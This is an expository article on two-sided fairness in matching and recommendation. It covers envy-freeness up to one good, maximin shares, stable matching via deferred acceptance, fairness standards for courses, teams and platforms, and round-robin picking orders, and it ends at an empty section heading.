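# Two-Sided Fairness in Many-to-Many Matching and Recommendation

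## Fair division, matching, and what changes when both sides have preferences

Two-sided fairness is the problem of pairing the members of two groups so that the result is fair within each group. For example, universities place students in courses, sports leagues distribute players among teams, and online marketplaces choose which products to show to which shoppers. Each pairing benefits or harms people on both sides, so a rule that spreads the gains evenly over one group can spread them very unevenly over the other.

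Most of the ideas come from two older fields. Fair division studies how to split resources among people who value them differently. Matching theory studies how to pair people up when both sides rank their possible partners. The two fields developed mostly separately, and as late as 2025, *Two-Sided Fairness in Many-to-One Matching* (Igarashi, Kamiyama and colleagues) reported few connections between them.

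### Dividing goods that have no preferences

Hugo Steinhaus introduced the first formal model of fair division in 1948, which concerned dividing a cake that can be cut anywhere. Course seats and heirlooms cannot be divided, so the version relevant here has $n$ agents and $m$ indivisible goods, and each good goes to exactly one agent.

Agent $i$ has a valuation $v_i$, a function that assigns a number to every bundle (set) of goods. The valuation is additive if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of the goods in it: $v_i(S)=\sum_{g\in S}v_i(g)$. An additive valuation can't represent a good whose value depends on which other goods the agent gets. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (Hsu, 2025) gives the example of dog food, which is useful to someone who also gets the dog but not to someone who gets only a cat. Researchers mostly assume additivity anyway, since it needs only one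 number per good.

An allocation gives agent $i$ the bundle $A_i$. It is envy-free if nobody prefers another agent's bundle to their own, that is, if $v_i(A_i)\ge v_i(A_j)$ for every pair $i,j$. With one good and two agents who both want it, no allocation is envy-free. Larger cases can fail less obviously, as in this one from a survey by Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*:

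| | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ | $g_4$ | $g_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Agent 3 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In an envy-free allocation, each of the three agents gets a bundle worth at least a third of their total value for all the goods. Agent 3's total is 32, so agent 3 needs either $g_1$ or all four of the other goods. If agent 3 takes the other four, another agent gets nothing. If agent 3 takes $g_1$, four goods remain, but agent 1 needs at least three of them (to reach a third of 28) and agent 2 needs at least two (to reach a third of 29). So no envy-free allocation exists.

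Envy-freeness is usually relaxed to envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). Agent $i$ may envy agent $j$, provided that removing some single good from $j$'s bundle would eliminate the envy, meaning that $v_i(A_i)\ge v_i(A_j\setminus\{g\})$ for some $g\in A_j$. Lipton and colleagues used the idea implicitly in 2004, and Budish defined it formally in 2011.

The simplest way to get an EF1 allocation is round robin, in which agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good. If the agents in the table pick in the order 1, 2, 3, with ties going to the lower-numbered good, agent 1 takes $g_1$, agent 2 takes $g_5$ and agent 3 takes $g_2$. In the second round agent 1 takes $g_3$ and agent 2 takes $g_4$, which leaves no good for agent 3. The agents value their own bundles at 17, 12 and 3 respectively.

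Agent 3 values its own bundle at 3, agent 1's at 23, and agent 2's at 6, so it envies both other agents. It would value agent 1's bundle at only 3 without $g_1$, and agent 2's at only 3 without $g_4$, so removing one item from each bundle eliminates the envy. The other two agents envy nobody, so the allocation is EF1.

Suppose Ann picks before Bob in every round. Bob's pick was still available when Ann made hers, so in each round she likes her own pick at least as much as his, and she does not envy him. Bob likes his pick in each round at least as much as Ann's pick in the next round, so he does not envy her either if he ignores her first good.

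The second half of the argument needs only that everyone picks once per round, so a designer can change the order from round to round without losing EF1. The argument also needs additive valuations, because it adds up comparisons good by good. Hsu gives a counterexample for non-additive valuations, with two agents and six goods. Both agents value a bundle at 1 per good, except that agent 2 values any bundle with two or more odd-numbered goods at 10. If ties go to the lower number, agent 1 collects all the odd-numbered goods and agent 2 gets a bundle it values at 3. Agent 2 still values agent 1's bundle at 10 after any one good is removed, so the allocation is not EF1.

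EF1 allocations still exist when valuations are not additive, as long as an extra good never makes a bundle worse. Lipton and colleagues' method gives each good in turn to an agent whom nobody envies. If there is no such agent, some agents form a circle in which each envies the next. Giving each of them the next agent's bundle makes them all happier, and repeating this eventually leaves an agent whom nobody envies.

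EF1 can still be a weak promise. In the example, agent 3 has to overlook a good worth 20 out of a total of 32. A different kind of promise, also from Budish, compares what each agent gets with a personal benchmark instead of with the other bundles. Imagine that you divide all the goods into $n$ bundles yourself, knowing that you will receive the worst one. The most you can guarantee yourself this way is your maximin share (MMS):

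$$\mathrm{MMS}_i=\max_{(P_1,\dots,P_n)}\ \min_{k}\ v_i(P_k),$$

where the maximum runs over all ways of dividing the goods into $n$ bundles. It extends the old rule for sharing a cake between two people, under which one cuts and the other chooses.

In the table, the maximin shares (MMS) are 6, 7 and 6. Agent 3, for instance, can guarantee 6 by putting $g_1$ in one bundle and pairing the other goods. Round robin in the order 1, 2, 3 gave agent 3 a bundle worth 3, half of that share, so an EF1 allocation can leave an agent well below their MMS. In the order 1, 3, 2, with the same tie-breaking rule, the agents get 17, 7 and 6, so everyone reaches their share. The EF1 argument holds for both orders, so it gives no reason to prefer the second.

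An allocation that gives everyone their maximin share does not always exist. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang built a counterexample with three agents, and researchers have since looked for the largest fraction of the share that everyone can always be given. For an arbitrary number of agents, the best fraction so far is 7/9, which Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations*, credit to Huang and Zhou. Feige and Grinberg (2026), in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*, list higher fractions for small groups, 11/12 for three agents and 4/5 for four. No method can guarantee more than 39/40 with three agents or 20/21 with four.

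In November 2026 these two teams independently proved that the best possible fraction tends to 1 as the number of agents grows, but the convergence that Lin and colleagues can prove is very slow. Their bound on the shortfall is of the order of $(\log\log n/\log n)^{1/8}$, which is about 0.8 for a million agents. Even if the constant in front were 1, the bound would guarantee only about a fifth of the maximin share, so 7/9 is still the figure to rely on at any realistic size.

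### Matching people who rank each other

So far only one side has had a stake in the outcome. A matching problem has two groups, and the members of each rank the members of the other. Gale and Shapley, in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted in 2013), proposed stability as the property to aim for. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair, meaning two people who would both gain by pairing with each other instead of a current partner.

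Their procedure for finding a stable matching is deferred acceptance. The members of one side propose, each starting at the top of their list. Anyone who receives proposals holds the best one so far and rejects the others, and rejected proposers move on to the next person on their lists. When the proposals stop, the held ones become matches. The result has no blocking pair, because any proposer who likes someone better than their final partner has already proposed to that person, who rejected them in favor of a preferred proposer.

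Shah's lecture slides *Fair Matching* work through an example with three people on each side. Albert and Charles rank Diane first, Emily second and Fergie last, while Bradley ranks Emily first, Diane second and Fergie last. On the other side, Emily and Fergie rank Albert first, Bradley second and Charles last, while Diane ranks Bradley first, Albert second and Charles last.

When Albert, Bradley and Charles propose, Albert is matched with Diane, Bradley with Emily, and Charles with Fergie after Diane and Emily both reject him. When Diane, Emily and Fergie propose, Diane is matched with Bradley, Emily with Albert, and Fergie with Charles after Albert and Bradley both reject her. Both matchings are stable. In the first, Albert and Bradley get their first choices while Diane and Emily get their second choices. In the second, the reverse is true.

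In general, deferred acceptance gives every proposer the best partner they have in any stable matching, and everyone on the receiving side the worst. Two people are *possible partners* if some stable matching pairs them. Suppose a possible partner refuses a proposer, and the first time this happens, Wendy refuses Max in favour of Ned. Some stable matching $S$ pairs Max with Wendy, and in it Ned has another partner. No possible partner has refused Ned yet, so he has not proposed to anyone he ranks below his partner in $S$. He has proposed to Wendy, so he prefers her to that partner. She prefers him to Max, so Ned and Wendy form a blocking pair in $S$, which is a contradiction. The claim about the receiving side follows. If Wendy did worse in some other stable matching, she and her partner from deferred acceptance would block it, because she is his best possible partner.

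A designer who chooses which side proposes also decides which side gains, and cannot justify that choice by pointing out that the matching is stable.

Deferred acceptance carries over to cases where one side takes several partners, such as hospitals hiring residents. Researchers often analyze these cases in terms of justified envy, which a resident has toward a colleague if the resident prefers the colleague's hospital and that hospital prefers the resident to the colleague. A stable matching has no justified envy and no waste, where waste means that a resident would rather move to a hospital that has a free place and would take them.

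Under this standard, a person's claim to a place depends on how much the other side wants them. Freeman, Micha and Shah (2021), in *Two-Sided Matching Meets Fair Division*, question whether that is always appropriate. Instructors may prefer students with high grades, but universities do not usually allocate course places on that basis, and it is not clear that they should. EF1 and MMS give all agents on a side equal claims, however popular they are.

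An allocation without justified envy can also be very lopsided for the side that takes several partners. Igarashi and Kamiyama's team consider participants who do not mind which team they join. No participant envies another, so every allocation is free of justified envy. Suppose two teams both value six participants at 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and one team gets the best three while the other gets the worst three. The totals are 15 and 6. Even without its best participant, the stronger team's group is worth 9 to the weaker team, which values its own at 6, so the allocation is not EF1 for the teams. Round robin would have produced totals of 12 and 9.

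### The many-to-many model

Freeman, Micha and Shah combine the two traditions in one model, and most of the notation in this area follows theirs. The model has a left group $N^\ell$ of $n^\ell$ agents and a right group $N^r$ of $n^r$ agents. Agent $i$ on the left can have at most $d^\ell_i$ partners, and agent $j$ on the right can have at most $d^r_j$. These limits are called degree constraints.

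A matching is a table of zeros and ones, $M$, with a row for each left agent and a column for each right agent. $M(i,j)=1$ means that $i$ and $j$ are partners. The ones in row $i$ give the set $M^\ell_i$ of $i$'s partners, and the ones in column $j$ give the set $M^r_j$ of $j$'s partners. The degree constraints cap the number of ones in each row and column.

Every match creates two utilities at once. If $i$ and $j$ are partners, $i$ gets $u^\ell_i(j)$ and $j$ gets $u^r_j(i)$, and the two numbers need have nothing to do with each other. Both sides are additive:

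$$u^\ell_i(M^\ell_i)=\sum_{j}M(i,j)\,u^\ell_i(j),\qquad u^r_j(M^r_j)=\sum_{i}M(i,j)\,u^r_j(i).$$

Only actual partners count in these sums, since $M(i,j)$ is zero for everyone else.

Left agents compare their rows and right agents compare their columns. If two students trade courses, the totals for both students and both courses can change, because each course now has a different set of students.

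A matching is complete if the number of ones equals the smaller of $\sum_i d^\ell_i$ and $\sum_j d^r_j$, so that at least one side has as many partners as its constraints allow. Some such requirement is necessary because the empty matching gives everybody nothing and so causes no envy.

Completeness is already harder to get than it looks. Take three students and three courses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Each student takes two courses and each course has two seats. Let the students pick by round robin. Student 1 likes $a$ best, then $b$; student 2 likes $b$ best, then $a$; student 3 likes $c$ best. The first round goes $a$, $b$, $c$. In the second round student 1 takes $b$ and student 2 takes $a$. The one remaining seat is in $c$, which student 3 already has:

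| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Student 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Student 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

That is five matches out of a possible six. To reach six, student 1 or student 2 has to swap a second choice for $c$. A course with two seats differs from two separate goods because no student can use both seats. This example does not yet include the courses' preferences.

One-sided fair division is the special case of the model in which the agents are on the left with no effective limit on partners ($d^\ell_i=m$), the goods are on the right with $d^r_j=1$, and each good's utility $u^r_j(i)$ is the same for all $i$. Each column then holds at most one 1, a matching is complete when it gives away every good, and every matching is fair to the right side.

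In the same setting, if agents on one side may have only one partner each, every matching is EF1 for that side, even one that gives somebody the worst partner available. When one agent envies another's partner, ignoring that partner leaves the other agent with nothing, which is worth zero, so the envy disappears. This is why Freeman and colleagues, who require EF1 on both sides at once (DEF1) and a maximin share for both sides (DMMS), work with agents who have several partners each. Fairness to a side with single partners has to rest on something else, such as the absence of justified envy.

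### Courses, teams and platforms

Three cases recur in the literature, and they fill in the model differently.

When students are matched to courses, each student takes several courses and each course has several students, so EF1 is a nontrivial condition on both sides. Students value courses, and $u^r_j(i)$ is the value that the teacher in charge of course $j$ places on student $i$, perhaps based on grades or on whether the student has the prerequisites.

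*Fair Division with Two-Sided Preferences* (Igarashi, Kawase and colleagues, 2022) starts with a youth sports league that is about to begin its season and must assign players to teams. Many leagues run drafts based on round robin, but a draft ignores the players' preferences, and players may care which manager they know or how far they live from the training ground. If every team were indifferent among all the players, swapping two of them would leave the teams no worse off and might please both players, but a plain draft has no step for finding such swaps. Each player joins only one team, so every assignment satisfies EF1 on the players' side.

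On a platform, customers receive recommendations and producers supply the recommended products. Each customer sees a short list, and many customers may see the same product. A customer's utility is relevance, a predicted score for how much they would like the product, while a producer's is exposure, the attention its products receive from all customers. The simplest models, including the one behind the recommendation method FairRec, make producers indifferent among customers. Producers are then similar to the goods in one-sided division, except that a producer can have many partners and cares how many. If each viewer is worth the same to every producer, EF1 among producers means that their viewer counts differ by at most one, which is a demanding requirement when the same few products are the most relevant for nearly every customer.

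## Deciding what each side is owed

The model represents everyone's preferences and limits, but a designer still has to decide what a fair matching must give each person. The designer has to decide this before choosing an algorithm, because the main definitions of fairness conflict even in very small cases.

### Equal claims

Suppose that everybody on a side has an equal claim to good partners. EF1 within each side expresses this idea, and Freeman and colleagues call a matching double envy-free up to one match (DEF1) if it is EF1 on both sides at once. For every two left agents $i$ and $i'$ where $i'$ has any partners, some partner $j$ of $i'$ must satisfy

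$$u^\ell_i(M^\ell_i)\ \ge\ u^\ell_i(M^\ell_{i'}\setminus\{j\}),$$

and the same must hold for every two right agents.

A registrar may know how students rank the courses but not how much more they value their first choice than their second. SD-DEF1 (SD stands for stochastic dominance) is a stronger condition that uses only rankings. For every number $t$, the number of $i$'s $t$ favourites matched to $i$ may fall short of the number matched to $i'$ by at most one.

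A matching that passes this test is DEF1 for all additive values consistent with the rankings. Let $v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots$ be $i$'s values in order of preference, followed by a zero. A bundle containing $c_t$ of $i$'s top $t$ choices is worth $\sum_t (v_t-v_{t+1})\,c_t$ to $i$. Removing $i$'s favorite partner from the other agent's bundle lowers each of that bundle's nonzero counts by one. None of its counts then exceeds the matching count for $i$'s own bundle, so the reduced bundle is worth no more to $i$ than $i$'s own.

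Since an EF1 bundle can still be a poor one, Freeman and colleagues also extend the maximin share to both sides:

$$\mathrm{MMS}^\ell_i=\max_{M}\ \min_{i'\in N^\ell}\ u^\ell_i(M^\ell_{i'}).$$

Unlike in the one-sided version, the division that agent $i$ imagines must be a matching $M$ that respects the degree constraints, so a student cannot put the same course into a bundle twice or use more seats than a course has. A matching satisfies the double maximin share guarantee (DMMS) if everyone on both sides gets at least their share. For each guarantee, a complete matching that satisfies it either does not always exist or is not known to always exist, as a later section discusses.

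### Four students and four courses

DEF1 and DMMS don't account for the other side's preferences, so both can conflict with stability. Freeman and colleagues show this with an example in which each side has four agents, each agent gets two partners, and all agents on a side rank the other side identically. To put numbers on their example, suppose all four students value courses A, B, C and D at 8, 5, 2 and 1, and all four courses value students 1, 2, 3 and 4 at 8, 5, 2 and 1.

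In the only stable complete matching, students 1 and 2 each take A and B, and students 3 and 4 each take C and D. If student 1 did not take B, student 1 would take C or D, and student 3 or 4 would hold one of B's two seats. Student 1 and B would both gain by pairing up, so they would block the matching. The same argument applies to every other pairing of student 1 or 2 with A or B. The table compares this matching with another one.

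| | Stable matching | Value | Alternative | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | A, B | 13 | A, D | 9 |
| Student 2 | A, B | 13 | B, C | 7 |
| Student 3 | C, D | 3 | B, C | 7 |
| Student 4 | C, D | 3 | A, D | 9 |

The numbers for courses A to D are the same as those for students 1 to 4.

In the stable matching, student 3 has courses worth 3. Student 1's courses are worth 5 to student 3 even without A, so the matching is not DEF1. It also fails DMMS, because each student's maximin share is 7. The bundles AD, AD, BC and BC guarantee 7, and no division does better, since only two bundles can contain A and the best pair without A is worth 7. The alternative matching satisfies both DEF1 and DMMS.

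The DMMS failure does not depend on these numbers. As long as nobody is indifferent between two partners, AD and BC are both better than CD, so the stable matching gives the bottom two less than their share. DEF1 fails only if B is worth more than C and D together. With values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the stable matching would satisfy DEF1, but students 3 and 4 would still each get 3, less than their share of 5.

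Each matching gives the students 32 in total, so the choice only affects how that total is divided among them. The alternative also has problems. Student 4 does better than student 2, even though every course ranks student 4 last. Student 1 also prefers B to D, and B prefers student 1 to student 3. If they switched, both would end up with 13.

Stability differs from DEF1 and DMMS on whether being preferred by the other side strengthens a person's claim. Under stability it does. Student 3's envy of student 1 doesn't count, because A and B prefer the students they already have. Under DEF1 and DMMS, student 3's claim is as good as student 1's. Shah treats the choice between the two views as dependent on the application, and applications do differ in relevant ways.

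### When being wanted should count

One reason to let it count is that people can leave. In *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings*, Karni, Rothblum and Yona (2021) describe stability as the incentive to take part, since in a stable matching no two people can both do better by arranging something between themselves. The American market for medical residents offers some support. According to Shah's slides, hospitals in the 1940s made offers earlier and earlier, and the quality of matches fell. A central clearinghouse followed in the 1950s, and in 1984 Alvin Roth found that its procedure was a version of deferred acceptance. Couples increasingly stopped using the clearinghouse in the 1970s, and in 1998 it adopted a new procedure that accounted for their constraints.

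This argument is only as strong as people's ability to act on their preferences. A hospital and a doctor can sign a contract, but student 1 and course B can't do much if the university controls registration.

The other reason is merit. Over 2 million students sat India's Joint Entrance Examination for engineering colleges in 2021, and their ranks set the order in which they choose a college. Students who earned a high rank can fairly complain if a place they wanted goes to someone ranked lower. *On Achieving Fairness and Stability in Many-to-One Matchings* (Narang, Biswas and Narahari, 2020) also cites evidence that a stable procedure removed some glaring inefficiencies from these admissions.

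Still, the other side may have bad reasons for its preferences. Karni and colleagues give the example of hospitals that avoid residents who have children or who live in certain neighbourhoods. If every doctor ranks the same hospital first and that hospital discriminates in this way, every stable matching may be blatantly unfair.

Preferences can also perpetuate an old advantage. Narang and colleagues describe how students overlook newer Indian colleges, even those of competitive quality, in favour of established ones. Without strong students, the newer colleges can't build a reputation, so the next year's applicants rank them low again. The gap between newer and established colleges can widen even if every year's matching is stable.

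Equal claims are easiest to defend when everyone needs a place and the organiser can enforce the result. Courses are an example, since students need them to finish their degrees whatever their grades. Giving the best courses to the students with the best grades would also tend to widen the gap between high-achieving and low-achieving students.

Israel applies the same idea to medical graduates, who must complete an internship at an accredited hospital before they get a licence. *Assigning Israeli medical graduates to internships* (Bronfman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2015) explains that a lottery assigns most of them. For years it put the graduates in a random order and let each in turn pick a hospital with a free place. Each graduate gets only one place, so any assignment satisfies EF1, and graduates with equal claims have to be given equal chances instead. *Attracting medical school graduates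 to residency programs in remotely located hospitals* reports that the lottery was still running in January 2022, when 704 graduates of Israeli medical schools took part.

Other countries decide differently. France ranks its interns strictly, while the British and American residency matches take the hospitals' preferences into account. Even the Israeli rules are not purely egalitarian, because the student-run committee that writes them gives priority to groups including outstanding students, couples and parents.

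Ignoring the hospitals' preferences also made it possible to give more graduates their first choice. In 2014 the organisers introduced a method that starts from each graduate's chances under the old lottery and trades them. One graduate might give up a chance at a hospital they rank low for a better chance at one they prefer. Roth and Shorrer (2015), in *The redesign of the medical intern assignment mechanism in Israel*, point out that such trades are possible because the hospitals have no say. Of 496 graduates, 216 got their first choice, compared with 203 under the old method.

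### Positions in between

A designer can give the other side's preferences some weight without letting them fully determine the outcome. Igarashi and colleagues do this for teams, starting from an example with two teams and four players who all prefer team 1. Team 1 values the players at 3, 3, 2 and 2, and team 2 values them at 1, 1, 0 and 0.

For the matching to be EF1 for the teams, team 2 has to get one of the two best players. Team 1 must then get at least one of the players it values at 2, because otherwise it values its own players at 3 and team 2's players at 4, even after removing the best one. But the good player on team 2 wants to be on team 1, and team 1 would rather have that player than the weaker one it has. This is justified envy, so no assignment is both EF1 for the teams and free of justified envy for the players.

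The compromise is *team-justified EF1*. When team $i$ compares its players with team $j$'s, it ignores those on team $j$ who strictly prefer $j$ to $i$, and EF1 must hold for the rest. Here team 2 has no complaint even if all four players join team 1. Igarashi and colleagues also require teams of nearly equal size, but that helps team 2 very little in this case, because team 1 can take the two best players and leave team 2 with the two that team 2 values at 0. This standard owes almost nothing to a team that nobody wants to join, which seems right for a hospital that is unpopular because it is badly run, but wrong for one that is unpopular because it is remote.

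Another option is to base claims on a measure that neither side controls. Jain, Jha and Solanki (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Two-Sided Matching Markets*, study the assignment of teaching assistants to courses. An assistant has a valid complaint about a colleague if they prefer the colleague's course and their grade in it is at least as high as the colleague's. The complaint remains valid even if the instructor favours the colleague, perhaps because of an earlier project together. If two applicants with equal grades want the only post, the loser has a valid complaint whoever wins, so no assignment is fair.

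Karni and colleagues use lotteries to handle ties. They start from individual fairness, Dwork and colleagues' (2012) principle that similar people should get similar outcomes. Applying this principle requires a similarity metric, which measures how alike two people are for the purpose at hand, such as by the difference between their grades. Doctors with equal grades may want different hospitals, so Karni and colleagues require only that neither prefers the other's chances of getting each hospital to their own.

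This does not follow even if every hospital treats equally qualified doctors alike. Suppose three hospitals, North, East and West, have one post each. Ruth and Sam have the same grades, and every hospital breaks ties between them at random. Both want North most, but Ruth's second choice is East and Sam's is West. A third doctor, Tom, has a different specialty and wants West most, then North. North prefers Tom to the other two, and West prefers either of them to Tom.

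Under doctor-proposing deferred acceptance, Ruth and Sam first propose to North, and Tom proposes to West. If North keeps Sam, Ruth moves on to East and the procedure ends. If North keeps Ruth, Sam proposes to West, which drops Tom. Tom then proposes to North, which drops Ruth, and she goes to East. So Sam gets North half the time and Ruth never does, although they have the same grades and the same first choice.

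In this case, sending Tom to North, Sam to West and Ruth to East every time is fair. That matching is stable, and Ruth and Sam each prefer their own post to the other's. Karni and colleagues give algorithms that find fair and stable outcomes, under a suitably adapted definition of stability, when hospitals treat equally qualified doctors alike and the metric sorts doctors into classes without degrees of similarity. If either condition fails, no algorithm in a broad family that includes deferred acceptance can guarantee such an outcome.

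### Floors

Envy-freeness compares people with each other, so it doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum. Jain and colleagues reject it for courses for this reason, since no instructor envies another if every course gets bad teaching assistants. They instead require the average value of a course's assistants to reach a threshold. A threshold on the total would not work, because a course that needs ten assistants could reach 10 with people worth 1 each, while a course that needs one would have to find someone worth 10.

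On platforms, the usual floor is a minimum number of viewers. Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *FairRec*, define a producer's exposure as the number of customers to whom it is recommended, and require at least $\bar E$ for every producer. This resembles a minimum wage, they write, which limits poverty without making incomes equal. They argue that equal exposure could badly damage the recommendations and remove producers' incentive to improve. They also argue that a floor benefits the platform, since producers whom nobody sees will leave and customers will have less to choose from.

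If each of $m$ customers sees $k$ products and there are $n$ producers, the highest floor that everyone can have is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{mk}{n}\right\rfloor,$$

which is also each producer's maximin share when all viewers are worth the same. One of Patro and colleagues' datasets has 11,172 customers and 855 local businesses in New York. With 20 recommendations per customer, there are 223,440 places and the highest floor is 261 viewers. Guaranteeing that to everyone uses up 223,155 places and leaves 285 for the businesses that customers like best. So a floor at the full maximin share is nearly the equal exposure that Patro and colleagues wanted to avoid. At half that level, 130 viewers, about half of the places remain free. Patro and colleagues leave the level to the platform, and most of the real decision about fairness to producers lies there.

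A platform could meet the floor and satisfy EF1 for customers with lists that are equally useless to everyone. The later paper on the method, *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022), therefore stresses that recommendations must also be relevant.

### Welfare functions

A welfare function turns everyone's utilities into a single number, and the designer looks for the matching that makes it largest. Max-min welfare is the utility of the worst-off person on either side. Leximin refines it: among the matchings that are best for the worst-off person, choose those that are best for the second worst-off, and so on. Nash welfare is the product of all the utilities, or equivalently their geometric mean:

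$$\Big(\prod_{i\in N^\ell\cup N^r}u_i\Big)^{1/(n^\ell+n^r)}.$$

In the four-by-four example, the worst-off person gets 3 in the stable matching and 7 in the alternative. The geometric mean is about 6.2 in the stable matching and 7.9 in the alternative. No complete matching does better than the alternative by either measure.

Jain and Vaish (2023), in *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare under Two-Sided Preferences*, present Nash welfare as a middle ground between maximising the total and helping the worst off. Including both sides in the product matters. In their example with two workers and two firms, the best matching for the firms alone gives both workers nothing. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so Nash welfare for both sides excludes that matching if another gives everyone something.

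In one-sided division with additive values, maximising Nash welfare produces an EF1 allocation, but this guarantee does not carry over to two sides. Suppose six players value team 1 at 10 and team 2 at 1, and each team values every player at 1. Placing three players on each team gives a product of $3\times3\times10^3=9{,}000$. Placing five on team 1 and one on team 2 gives the maximum product, $5\times1\times10^5=500{,}000$, but team 2 still envies team 1 after ignoring one of team 1's players. Each player and each team contributes one factor to the product, so the larger side tends to dominate it.

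One advantage of Nash welfare over max-min is that it doesn't need a common unit for both sides. Multiplying all of one participant's values by a constant multiplies the Nash product by the same constant in every matching, so the best matching stays the same. Under max-min, if students score colleges out of 10 and colleges score students out of 1,000, the worst-off participant will nearly always be a student.

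Narang and colleagues sometimes assume that a student and a college place the same value on each other, equal to the quality of the opportunities that await the student. They also assume that both sides matter equally, which they acknowledge is debatable. They propose finding the leximin-best stable matching, which helps newer colleges only if there is more than one stable matching to choose from. The four-by-four example has only one. Their own model allows more because students can't object to empty places, so the designer can limit how many students the popular colleges take.

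### Individuals, groups and sides

DEF1, DMMS and max-min protect individuals. Group fairness compares statistics, usually averages, across groups that deserve protection, such as men and women. Neither kind of fairness implies the other, as the four-by-four example shows. If students 1 and 3 form one group and students 2 and 4 the other, the stable matching gives each group an average of 8, although one student in each group gets 13 and the other gets 3. If students 1 and 4 form one group and students 2 and 3 the other, the alternative matching, which is DEF1, gives the groups averages of 9 and 7. A gap of this size is harmless once but would be serious if the same group came out behind every term.

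Karni and colleagues also mention a criterion from Gusfield and Irving for balancing the two sides, which picks the stable matching with the smallest difference between the sums of the ranks that each side gives its partners. It doesn't always pick a single matching. In the example with Albert and Diane, the proposers' ranks sum to 5 and the other side's to 7 whichever side proposes, so the two stable matchings tie.

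The two sides can also have different standards. Freeman and colleagues use the same standard for both, which makes sense when both sides are people with similar stakes. Patro and colleagues give customers EF1 and producers a floor. Jain and colleagues protect teaching assistants from envy and guarantee courses a threshold, partly because they believe instructors care more about their own assistants than about those of other courses. A threshold also suits courses because their claims are largely those of their students, who need competent assistants regardless of what other courses get.

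Much of the choice depends on what information is available. The table lists what each standard requires and where it fits best.

| Standard | Information needed | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| DEF1 | Values on both sides; rankings are enough for SD-DEF1 | Course places, where all students and all courses have equal claims |
| DMMS | Values on both sides | Cases where everyone has several partners and needs a minimum they would accept as their own worst share |
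| Exposure floor | Numbers of customers and producers, and the length of the lists | Marketplaces, music and local search |
| Stability, or no justified envy | Rankings on both sides | Residencies and college admissions, where people can leave or have earned priority |
| Nash welfare | Values on both sides, in any units | Workers and firms, where nobody should end up with nothing |
| Max-min or leximin welfare | Values on both sides, in a common unit | Admissions where some colleges or students risk being left far behind |

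## Building a matching with limited envy on both sides

Freeman and colleagues' version of round robin, which uses a specially designed picking order, always finds a complete DEF1 matching when everyone on the left ranks the right side in the same order and everyone on the right ranks the left side in the same order. The method uses only these rankings, so people can still differ in how strongly they prefer one partner to another.

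In a training scheme, for example, trainees are on the left and mentors on the right, and everyone has several partners. The trainees agree on which mentors are best, perhaps by reputation, and the mentors agree on which trainees are best, perhaps by test scores.

### Measuring envy by rank

Write $\sigma_i(k)$ for trainee $i$'s $k$-th choice among the mentors. A matching is SD-EF1 for the trainees if, for every two trainees $i$ and $i'$ and every number $t$,

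$$\sum_{k=1}^{t} M(i,\sigma_i(k))\ \ge\ \sum_{k=1}^{t} M(i',\sigma_i(k))-1 .$$

This is the earlier rank-based test, written for one side only. If the mentors pass it too, the matching is SD-DEF1.

A matching that passes is EF1 for all additive values that fit the rankings, as shown earlier. The converse also holds. Suppose the inequality fails at some $t$, so that $i'$ has at least two more of $i$'s top $t$ choices than $i$ does. Let $i$ value each of those $t$ mentors at 1 and all the others at 0. These values fit the ranking, and $i$ still envies $i'$ after ignoring any one of the mentors of $i'$. An algorithm that sees only rankings can't rule out such values, so it needs this condition to guarantee EF1.

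The test is simpler when everyone on one side ranks the other side the same way. If all trainees rank the mentors identically, the inequality holds in both directions between any two trainees, so their numbers of top-$t$ mentors differ by at most one. With $n$ trainees and $n$ mentors who have $d$ partners each, the top $t$ mentors have $td$ places, so each trainee must have $td/n$ of these mentors, rounded down or up.

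With five people on each side and two partners each, the averages for the top one, two, three and four are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. So nobody can have both of the top two, and everybody must have at least one of the top three. This rules out only two of the ten possible pairs, the best two and the worst two.

### An order that fails

Number the people on each side from 0 to 4, with 0 the one whom the whole other side likes best. Let the trainees pick in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and then repeat it. Trainees 0 and 1 fill mentor 0's two places, and trainees 2 and 3 fill mentor 1's. Trainee 4 takes mentor 2, and trainee 0 joins them at the start of the second round. The rest follows in the same way:

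| Number | This trainee's mentors | This mentor's trainees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |

The trainees' bundles all pass, but the mentors' don't. Mentor 1 fails at $t=2$ because mentor 0 has the two best trainees and mentor 1 has neither, so the inequality would require 0 to be at least 1. Mentor 4, who has the two worst trainees, also fails.

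Whether a mentor's envy breaks EF1 depends on the mentors' values. If the mentors value the trainees at 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, mentor 4's pair is worth 13 and mentor 0's pair is worth 9 without its best member, so EF1 holds even for mentor 4. If the values are 10, 9, 2, 1 and 0, the rankings are the same, but mentor 1's pair is worth 3 and mentor 0's pair is still worth 9 without its best member, so EF1 fails.

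The trainees would have passed in any picking order. *Fair Allocation under Conflict Constraints via Strong Colorability* (Haviv, 2026) gives a general version of the reason for one-sided division when all agents rank the items the same way. If the items are listed from best to worst and the list is cut into blocks with one item per agent, any allocation that gives every agent one item from each block is SD-EF1. For any cutoff in the list, each block above it adds one item to every agent's count of items above the cutoff, and each block below it adds none. Only the block that contains the cutoff can make these counts differ, and by at most one.

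In the training scheme, the items are the ten places with mentors and the blocks are the two rounds of picking. Haviv studies items that cannot go to the same agent, as is the case for two places with the same mentor. Round robin never gives one person both places here, because one mentor's $d$ places go to $d$ consecutive pickers, who are all different people. So the designer can choose the picking order entirely for the mentors' benefit.

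### The designed order

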